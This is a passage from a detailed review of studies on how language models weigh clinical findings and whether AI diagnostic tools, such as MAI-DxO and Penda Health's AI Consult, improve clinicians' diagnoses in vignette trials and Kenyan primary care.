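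When inserted early, the strong version of the misleading finding lowered accuracy by 1 to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak version. The smallest difference was for Qwen3-8B, which nearly always answered too soon anyway and had few correct diagnoses to lose. Once all the original findings had arrived, the models still gave the wrong diagnosis a probability 4 to 13 points higher after the strong version. Even when the misleading finding came after the boundary, the models ranked the right diagnosis first less often, by 4 to 18 points. By then the earlier findings had already excluded the wrong diagnosis, so a finding in its favour should have changed very little.

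The opposite mistake is to give a decisive finding too little weight. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,383 pairs of cases. In each pair, the second case replaces the first case's decisive findings, which changes the correct diagnosis. The table shows what three models did with the second case after diagnosing the first correctly. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

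| Model | First case right | Kept the old diagnosis | Switched to the right one | Gave some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models default to a familiar pattern and ignore the details of the patient. This is hard to establish from their cases, because they used only those whose two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable in the source data, and a model that chose between the two at random would keep the old diagnosis half the time. It is safer to conclude that findings meant to decide between the two diagnoses often failed to do so.

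The models could recognise the significance of those findings in another setting. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 had checked whether each altered case pointed to its new diagnosis, and a pair was included only if at least two of them agreed that it did. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or both had therefore endorsed the new diagnosis in every pair.

### Irrelevant details

Language models can give weight to details that deserve none. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of American medical licensing exam questions. In one question, a man smells of alcohol, slurs his speech and walks unsteadily. When the added sentence said that his aunt's friend carries sweets because of low blood sugar, GPT-4o diagnosed the man with low blood sugar.

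Such sentences lowered accuracy by 1 to 18%, depending on the model and the kind of sentence. Commercial models lost just under 4% on average and general open-weight models about 11%. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference, and additional training on medical text did not reliably help. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) reports a similar test with neurosurgery questions, in which every model lost accuracy.

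The exam format probably exaggerates the problem, because exam writers seldom include a detail for no reason, and Vishwanath and colleagues built each distracting sentence from the terms of a wrong answer option. GPT-4o's output described one of these sentences as a "hint". But records of real conversations contain many stray remarks, and software that drafts notes from a recorded consultation may include them.

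Language models can also change a finding's weight before it reaches any diagnostic tool. "Possible pneumonia" on a scan report should count for less than "pneumonia". In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested three language models on 1,200 clinical documents and found that the models often preserved fewer than half of the original expressions of uncertainty.

### How far should a new finding move an opinion?

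Medical schools have long used script concordance tests to assess whether students give findings the right weight. Each question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or a treatment, and adds one new finding. The student marks on a scale how much the finding should raise or lower confidence in the proposal. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and a student typically gets full credit for the panel's most common answer and partial credit for answers that fewer experts chose.

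*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an early version of a study that McCoy and colleagues published in 2025, tested four models on 750 such questions. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The models matched or outperformed medical students on several of the exams, but fell short of senior trainees and fully qualified specialists. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the researchers blamed overconfidence.

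These scores measure agreement with experts, who also misjudge findings, as the Tehran cardiology survey showed. When a model disagrees with the panel, the score can't show which of them is wrong. A stricter test would compare how much a finding shifts the model's stated probability with the finding's published likelihood ratio.

Ling's study tracked such shifts over the first three requests for findings. The probabilities moved by similar amounts whether the model had requested the findings itself or had picked them from the completed case (0.53 against 0.63 on a scale of total change). But the probability of the right diagnosis rose by only 8 percentage points in the first situation and by 30 in the second. A large change of opinion is therefore no sign that a model is getting closer to the truth. (Ling's main text names GPT-5.5 as the main model and the appendix names DeepSeek V3.2, so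 it is unclear which one these figures describe.)

The most favourable evidence comes from *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), which followed an AI agent through the work-up of 546 hospital admissions. The agent's average probability for the true disease rose from 68% on the history alone to 91% at the end. A CT report raised it by an average of 21 percentage points, an ultrasound report by 11, a set of laboratory results by 5 and the physical examination by 4. This order is plausible, and in the individual cases shown, the probability of a disease fell when a result was evidence against it. However, the agent only had to choose among the tested diseases and "none of these", and averages can hide findings that it weights too heavily in one patient and too lightly in another.

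### Two remedies

Feng and colleagues first reran every case in which a model had answered too early, this time blocking any diagnosis before the boundary. Accuracy on those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. Across all 1,050 cases, the gain ranged from 5 points for the Kimi models, which seldom answered early, to 45 points for Qwen3-8B.

No clinic could use this remedy, because it requires knowing where the boundary is. The annotators found the boundary by reading the whole case with a list of ten diagnoses that included the right one. Waiting for the next finding also carries no risk in MedEVM, whereas a real patient may get worse while the doctor waits for a test.

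The second remedy, EVD-Harness, needs no boundary. It consults a reference collection compiled from other case reports, which lists the findings that distinguish easily confused diseases. The model proposes a diagnosis, and a separate call to the same model reviews the proposal and must quote the findings that support it. Ordinary software then checks that each quotation appears word for word in the patient's record. If the proposal fails the review or the quotation check, the system waits for the next finding.

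Accuracy rose in all five models tested, by 12 to 51 percentage points, and shuffling the findings now changed fewer than 5% of diagnoses. Feng and colleagues also examined the system's components on 200 cases to show where the gains came from.

| Model | Model alone | New format only | Format and review | Format and reference collection | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5% | 57.5% | 63.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
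| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.5% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.0% | 46.5% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 63.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.5% | 60.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.5% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 86.5% |

"New format" means that the model saw only its last two actions instead of all of them, and that the software handled its replies differently. For every model except Claude, the reference collection contributed more than the review. The quotation check confirms only that a finding is in the record. The same model that proposed the diagnosis still judges whether the finding supports it.

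The review can also reject good answers. On exam-style questions that gave all the information at once, all five models scored higher without it. Claude Opus 4.8 got 77.6% right without the review and 69.8% with it.

Most of the researchers work at Ant Healthcare, part of the Chinese company Ant Group, and they designed the remedy they tested. Other groups have not yet shown that it works on patients whose diagnosis falls outside a list of ten.

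A related weakness is that models that state their confidence from scratch at every turn tend to return to the same few striking details and lose what they inferred earlier. MedClarify, a question-asking system by Wong and colleagues, keeps earlier findings in the calculation by applying Bayes' rule outside the model. However, the model still estimates how well each new finding fits each disease, and the calculation does not correct a wrong weight.

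### Are these faults of the prompt, or of older models?

Better prompts would remove most of the errors behind Claude Opus 4.8's poor result in MedEVM. On its own, it gave no answer in 60% of the 1,050 cases. In the 200-case comparison, changing the format doubled its accuracy from 37.5% to 75%, without any added medical knowledge or review. The 37.5% figure is therefore a poor measure of how Claude weighs findings.

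The same change slightly lowered the accuracy of the other four models, so it does not explain their errors. The results are also less stable than they look. Feng and colleagues report that Kimi K2.6 diagnosed too early in 17% of cases in one experiment and in 50% in another that used the same cases, without explaining the difference.

The other defence is that the problem fades in newer models, which seems right for irrelevant details. In Vishwanath and colleagues' study, models that did better on the original questions had smaller drops in score when distracting sentences were added. Two models built for reasoning, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were among the least affected. Mass General Brigham's *ai chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* describes a comparison of 21 models in which newer ones generally did better across the stages of a case. Overall scores ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash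 to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. The models were still weakest at the start of a case, when information is scarce.

Progress is harder to see when a medically relevant finding points to the wrong diagnosis. The two newest Qwen models in MedEVM lost the most accuracy when given strong misleading findings (25 and 27 points), partly because they had diagnosed more cases correctly without them. In *MedEinst*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original cases, but they more often kept the original diagnosis after the cases were altered. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

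### Does the explanation show which findings mattered?

A model's explanation sometimes reveals its mistake. When GPT-4o diagnosed low blood sugar in the man who smelled of alcohol, its explanation cited the sweets, so a doctor who read it would have spotted the error at once.

Other explanations leave out the finding that should have decided the case. Chen and colleagues examined GPT-5's written reasoning in the altered cases it got wrong. In over 35% of them, the reasoning never mentioned the deciding finding. In the rest, it mentioned the finding but either analysed it too briefly or explained it away to keep the first diagnosis.

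A language model's explanation for a diagnosis may be sensible but not give the real reasons. The model could justify a diagnosis of myasthenia gravis by the patient's drooping eyelids when it had relied mostly on the family history. Reading the explanation would not reveal this, but deleting the family history and running the model again would. Sim and Chen (2025) call the question of how language models reach their answers "surprisingly underexplored", particularly in medicine.

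*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* offers a record of each disease's probability after every test result as a partial substitute for a written explanation. A doctor can see which result came just before the probabilities shifted. But the researchers obtained these probabilities through queries separate from the process that chose the tests, so the record may not show why the agent ordered a particular scan.

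A tester can check a model's explanation by deleting the findings it cites and running the case again. If the diagnosis and its probability stay the same, those findings were not needed for the answer. They may still have contributed, because another finding can provide the same information. For example, if the tester deletes yellow skin, yellow eyes still indicate jaundice. The tester then has to delete the overlapping findings together.

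## Do these tools improve diagnosis on test cases?

A tool that weighs some findings wrongly can still be useful, because clinicians misjudge findings too. Studies of its usefulness make three easily confused comparisons: the tool with clinicians, clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't, and clinicians who have the tool with the tool alone. Only the second comparison shows whether the tool helps clinicians. A tool can outscore every physician in a study and still make no difference to their diagnoses if they ignore its good suggestions or don't know how to get them.

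### MAI-DxO against generalists

MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, has the widest lead over physicians. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that most medical AI models examine all of a patient's symptoms and results at once. MAI-DxO starts with only a few sentences and has to request the other findings.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system has a single ordinary language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks the tests that best separate those diseases, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After each debate,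 the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which also supplied the cases for INTERNIST-1's evaluation. A second language model, the gatekeeper, had the full case and answered only specific requests. A third compared the final diagnosis with the published one and counted it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

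Running on OpenAI's o3, MAI-DxO got 81.9% of the cases right and ordered tests worth an average of $4,735, compared with 78.6% and $7,850 for o3 with a plain prompt. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, so with a strong model the panel mainly saved money. Combining several panels raised accuracy to 85.5%, at a cost of $7,184. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. The plain model pursued a diagnosis of antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis for $3,431. MAI-DxO's questions covered hand sanitiser before it ordered any tests, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795.

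The 21 physicians diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly, and the best of them got 41%. They were generalists with a median of 12 years' experience, and they worked through 56 of the cases using the same gatekeeper. Nori and colleagues barred them from search engines, language models and other online sources because the cases are published online and a search could have revealed the answer. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that such conditions remove much of real practice, including textbooks and colleagues. The physicians were also told to finish as many cases as possible, and spent about 12 minutes on each.

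The peer-reviewed version, which *Science* published in October 2026, has a better baseline. MAI-DxO got 83% right. Physicians got 22% right without reference material and 36% with textbooks and web searches, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). The ban on references accounted for 14 points of the 61-point gap. Much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, according to the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). The system got its best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

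Even with references, the physicians are at a disadvantage in this comparison. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that they were not working as a team of specialists, as doctors would on cases like these. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist rather than trying to name the subtype. On data from American emergency admissions, the system got 80% right and physicians got 47%. The system was about as accurate as it had been on the journal cases, but the physicians did much better than they had on those cases, so its lead was smaller.

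### Records from a real emergency department

In an April 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, the actual records of emergency patients at Beth Israel in Boston. They graded its diagnoses at three stages between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). At each stage, the model had only the information physicians had at the time.

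Overall, o1 did better than two experienced physicians. In the early cases, it gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, about 67% of the time, compared with roughly 50 to 55% for physicians, according to the *Science* news report that Human Progress quotes. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones probably do better.

This is stronger evidence than a result on journal cases, because the records had the gaps and clutter of ordinary hospital notes. But o1 did not collect any findings, since nurses and doctors had already questioned and examined the patients and decided what to write down. The accuracy figure also doesn't show what would have happened to the patients, because a model can list the right disease and still give unsafe advice, as in Auger and Scott's headache conversations. The medical reference service epocrates, in *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic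 reasoning tasks* (2026), recommends such models only as a second opinion until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

### Physicians with and without a tool

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the first well-known randomised trial of a language model as a diagnostic aid, which found almost no benefit. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All could use their normal references, and a random half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the plausible range for the difference was from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

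These percentages are shares of the points available, not of patients diagnosed correctly. Physicians earned points for listing three possible diseases, giving the findings for and against each, choosing a final diagnosis and proposing next steps. The final diagnosis and next steps together earned at most four of the 19 points. A language model that lists many findings may therefore gain points that a hurried physician misses. On the final diagnosis alone, the physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better result, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

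A year later, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 other physicians on the same six vignettes with the same scoring. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case, compare its view with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. One group of 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could then revise their answers.

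Physicians scored 85% when they saw the model's analysis first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below 10 points. But on the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second.

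There was no separate control group, so the 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later got the model's second opinion. The 85% comes from a different randomised group, but the 82% comes from the same physicians a few minutes later, and some people improve an answer simply by looking at it again. A second look alone probably added little, because these physicians had already consulted references.

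After seeing the second opinion, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Perfect scores on this part increased from 61 to 88 out of 146 cases. The 12 declines came from the model's ordinary output, not the deliberately wrong advice used in other experiments.

A trial in Pakistan found a much larger benefit. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 physicians who had taken a course in AI, including how to use language models. Those who could use a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The two groups took about the same time per case.

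In 2026 Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model system that European regulators have certified for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the trial, in which 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, worked on three published cases of rare inflammatory disease. Physicians with Prof. Valmed put the right disease first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for those without it. They included the right disease among three suggested diagnoses in 49.2% of cases, compared with 39.2% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

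Prof. Valmed saved time. Physicians who used it took 94 seconds per case on average, while the others took 206. But their average confidence was 57%, far above their accuracy.

In the Prof. Valmed trial, physicians in the tool group were right 22% of the time before they consulted the tool and 33% afterwards. Without a separate control group, the whole 11-point rise would have looked like a benefit of the tool.

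### Does the physician add anything?

The table compares the assisted physicians with the tool alone. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the assisted physicians' advantage over unassisted physicians as a share of the tool's advantage over the same group.

| Trial | Without the tool | With the tool | Tool alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | about 10% |
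| Pakistani trial | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | about 70% |
| Everett and colleagues, tool second | 75% | 82% | 87% | about 60% |
| Everett and colleagues, tool first | 75% | 85% | 87% | about 80% |
| Prof. Valmed | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | no gap to close |

The first four rows use scores for the whole answer, and the last uses the share of cases with the right disease in first place. The shares are rough, especially since Everett and colleagues based the tool's 87% on only 30 responses. (Their abstract gives 90%, close to the median.)

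Physicians with the tool did not do better than the tool alone in any of these trials. The trials cannot show that the tool should diagnose without a physician, because both read the same text in a vignette. In a clinic, a physician can notice that the patient looks grey, go back and ask when the pain started, or doubt a blood pressure reading. A vignette provides findings that have already been gathered and checked, so the trials did not measure physicians' ability to do this. Goh and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't justify diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

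### Why the trials disagree

Case difficulty explains part of the disagreement, because a tool can raise scores only by supplying information the physicians lack. Prof. Valmed alone was no more accurate than the physicians without it, so even with perfect use, its advice could have helped only if it was right on cases they got wrong. The trial had three cases, so consistently missing one disease would lower the tool's accuracy by a third. In Pakistan, the physicians without a language model scored about 30 points lower than their counterparts in Goh's study, which left far more room for improvement.

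The Pakistani trial did not test AI education, although the paper concludes that the result underscores the need for it. Both groups had taken the course, so the difference between them shows the effect of access to a language model among trained physicians. The trial would also have needed untrained physicians, with and without the model, to measure the effect of the course. The comparison with Goh's untrained physicians is suggestive, but the two trials also differed in country, time allowed and baseline score.

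How the tool presents its advice probably matters too. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to their instructions, since GPT-4 alone had scored about the same in Goh's trial on the same vignettes. Everett's physicians had to paste in the whole case, so the model received every finding. Goh's physicians could use the chatbot however they liked, and if a physician asks one narrow question, the answer is based only on the findings included in it.

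Experience with generative AI may also explain some of the gain. In Everett's trial, 39% of the physicians used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in Goh's. In Goh's trial, physicians who used it more than monthly scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without, but the group was so small that the true effect could have been anywhere from 7 points worse to 16 points better.

The model was more likely to repeat the physician's diagnoses if it was given them before answering, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to ignore them and analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 cases where the physician went first, the model's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. A second opinion that repeats the first is least useful when the physician has missed the right disease. Physicians can avoid this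 by entering only the case and adding their own view after the model has answered.

### Five trials in one number

*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled five randomised trials and found a small average benefit of 0.182 standard deviations. With a benefit of that size, the average clinician with a tool would score higher than about 57% of clinicians without one. On Goh's vignettes, it would be a gain of about 3 points, based on the standard deviation of about 16 points that the researchers had expected.

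The plausible range for the average effect is 0.003 to 0.362, which barely excludes zero. Without the trial with the largest effect, the result is no longer statistically significant. The total of 12,657 participants is also misleading, because it combines 58 physicians from one trial with thousands of patients from others.

Pooling works best when trials test similar tools, but four of these five trials tested programs that mark abnormalities on chest X-rays, and the fifth tested a program that lists possible diseases in general medicine. None tested a language model, although Goh's trial had appeared 17 months before the search ended. The average effect across such different tools is a poor guide to any one of them. The prediction interval, which estimates where the effect of another such tool would fall, is more informative. It runs from −0.24 to 0.60, so another tool could improve diagnosis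 considerably, have no effect or make it somewhat worse.

The review's finding that tools help more in radiology is plausible, since an X-ray program has a narrow task and receives the whole image, but the figures behind it are unreliable. The review gives an effect of 0.381 for the four X-ray trials and 0.022 for the fifth trial, which was small and should not have pulled the overall average down as far as 0.182. It also gives 0.562 both as the combined effect of three chest X-ray trials and as the effect of one trial alone.

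### What a tidy case hides

Somebody has already taken the history, examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided which results to mention before a vignette reaches a tool. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians had curated and summarised their cases. They chose six of the 105 cases that Berner and colleagues used in 1994, leaving out simple and exceedingly rare ones. They also replaced terms that would give the answer away, for example by describing "livedo reticularis" as a purple, red, lacy rash. This makes the test harder, but the vignette still reports the rash, which a doctor in a clinic would miss if they didn't look at the patient's legs.

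Complete test cases cannot show whether a tool wrongly counts unasked questions as a no. In the first section's example, nobody had asked the patient the second question. If the vignette includes the patient's yes to that question, a tool with this fault and a tool that leaves unasked questions out of the calculation both give a probability of 67%. Without that answer, the faulty tool gives 12% and the other gives 40%.

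Testing on complete cases can also rank tools in the wrong order. Suppose tool A is right 90% of the time when it has every important finding and 50% of the time when one is missing, while tool B is right 85% and 70% of the time. A scores 5 points higher on complete vignettes. But if 40% of real patients are missing an important finding, A is right for 74% of all patients and B for 79%.

Microsoft's test avoids part of this problem because MAI-DxO has to ask for findings, but it always gets a result. At first, the gatekeeper replied "not available" when the published case did not include a result. Nori and colleagues found that this gave hints about which requests were off track, so they had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, and flagged only eight as possible problems.

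The gatekeeper's invented results make the comparison fairer, but they prevent the test from showing what MAI-DxO does when a result is unobtainable. When INTERNIST-1 could not obtain a result, it relaxed its criteria and made the diagnosis anyway. The gatekeeper also replies immediately and in clinical language, whereas a patient may be confused and a laboratory may take two days.

Nori and colleagues point out that none of their 304 cases involves a healthy person or a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false alarms. A tool that overestimates the pre-test probability of rare diseases would do well on such cases but, in practice, would recommend scans for too many people with ordinary headaches.

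A tool can get a finding wrong even when the case is complete. In Everett's trial, GPT-4's output described a patient as having a fever, although the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold. The physician noticed and corrected the error, which was possible because the vignette included the temperature. A physician can't check a tool's output against a finding that is missing from the case. Researchers could test for this problem by repeating these trials with one decisive finding deleted from each case and counting how often the physician asks for it or the tool prompts for it.

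## What happened when clinics used them with patients?

Researchers prepare the cases for a vignette trial, but in a clinic the tool gets only what the clinician has had time to write down. Much of the evidence on language models in this situation comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of its patients without a doctor. A tool in their software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes.

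### What AI Consult receives

The tool described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) checks the electronic record as the officer fills it in during the visit. Each time the officer finishes a key field (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends everything typed so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow is a message the officer can choose to open, and red is a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the plan or leave it as it is.

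The model doesn't hear or examine the patient, so it has no access to findings the officer leaves out, but it can prompt the officer to look for them. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but she got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. The alert depended on somebody having recorded that heart rate. When Njeri checked, she heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

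Penda set the tool to show a red alert when vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, were missing. In early testing, gaps in the patient's history triggered many red alerts too. Penda thought these requests for more history were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the officers' way of working too much. It therefore relaxed the threshold so that some incomplete histories would not trigger a red alert.

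An earlier version, which officers had to open with a button, sometimes treated an unrecorded finding as absent. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024. One answer described the patient as having no signs of dehydration, although the notes did not mention hydration. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 answers (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine or the omission of a critical possible diagnosis. In 67 of those visits, the officer adopted at least part of this advice in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool reduced a risk in the officer's first notes. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the potentially harmful advice.

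### The 2025 study

In early 2025, Penda gave the new background version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. To measure errors, 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

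After a one-month introduction, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it (plausible range 7 to 24%). They also made 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer history-taking errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error every 18 visits, implying an error rate of about 35% without it and 29% with it. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* calls the baseline error rates unusually high and warns that these rates and the non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions.

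Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether the diagnosis was wrong (a kappa of only 0.23). Random disagreement usually makes a difference between groups harder to detect, so it doesn't explain the result. A more serious problem is that the physicians rated written records rather than patients. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A diagnosis looks better supported when the note includes the findings behind it, even if the examination was no better. Clinicians with the tool also prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines. Fuller notes alone are less likely to explain this, though they can make a prescription look more justified too.

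The 16% also includes the effect of a campaign to get officers to use the tool. During the first month, diagnostic errors fell by only 6%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then coached the officers and showed each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says the company also advised on the tool's development. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could affect the result, but an independent trial was still needed, particularly one that followed the patients. When Penda called patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the tool group were not feeling better,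 compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients responded.

### The randomised trial

The follow-up trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation funded it, and six Kenyan family physicians judged the outcomes without knowing which patients' clinical officers had the tool. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the analysis. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without.

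The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

These percentages show a slightly higher failure rate with the tool, but after adjustment for which clinic and which officer treated the patient, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it (odds ratio 0.77). The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, whichever officer is on duty, the overall percentages make the tool look worse than it is.

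The invented numbers below show how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,200 (2.7%) | 28 of 1,200 (2.3%) |

A tool can do better at each clinic but worse overall if most of its patients come from clinics where failure is more common. This is a likely cause of the reversal in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, though they don't explain it. Their estimates favour the tool at 14 of 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

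Neither figure shows whether the tool helps or harms patients. The raw difference is eight failures among more than 9,000 patients. The plausible range for the adjusted odds ratio is 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool might have cut the odds of failure by almost half or raised them slightly. In absolute terms, the range is from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers chose a sample size that could detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. On their assumptions, if the tool prevented a quarter of failures, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant result. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the tool group and 17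 in the other.

### Why fewer errors may not show up in patients' health

The trial does not contradict the 2025 study. Even if every treatment failure came from a diagnostic error and all such errors were equally dangerous, reducing errors by 16% would only reduce failures from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. The trial was designed to detect a drop to 10. The real effect would probably be smaller, because treatment also fails for other reasons, such as patients not taking their medicine.

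Raters in the 2025 study found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits, but treatment failed within two weeks in only about 2% of patients in the later trial, so most of the errors can't have caused a treatment failure in that time. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston says that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may change outcomes only slightly, partly because many people in primary care have illnesses that get better without treatment.

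Other errors do harm later. In an example from OpenAI, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis but overlooked signs of anaemia in the patient's blood results. After an alert, the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. Treating it could matter a great deal to that patient over the following year, but missing it would probably not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days.

Patients' later behaviour is also a poor guide to whether their care was right. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A tool that leads officers to withhold unnecessary antibiotics could therefore improve care and still lead more patients to seek care elsewhere.

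### Better diagnoses or better notes?

The family physicians in the Kenyan trial also rated 2,000 records. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (plausible range 1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan and 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the notes. The gains could be this similar because fuller notes made the diagnoses and treatment plans look better, or because the tool improved all three.

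The tool did not clearly improve more specific measures. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those assessed without it. Among young children assessed for malnutrition, they diagnosed it in 38% with the tool and 36% without it. Correct use of antibiotics in patients with a fever was also similar in the two groups. All these differences could be due to chance.

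Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested more directly whether relying on written notes gives a misleading picture. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who had never met the patients rated some of the same plans from the written notes.

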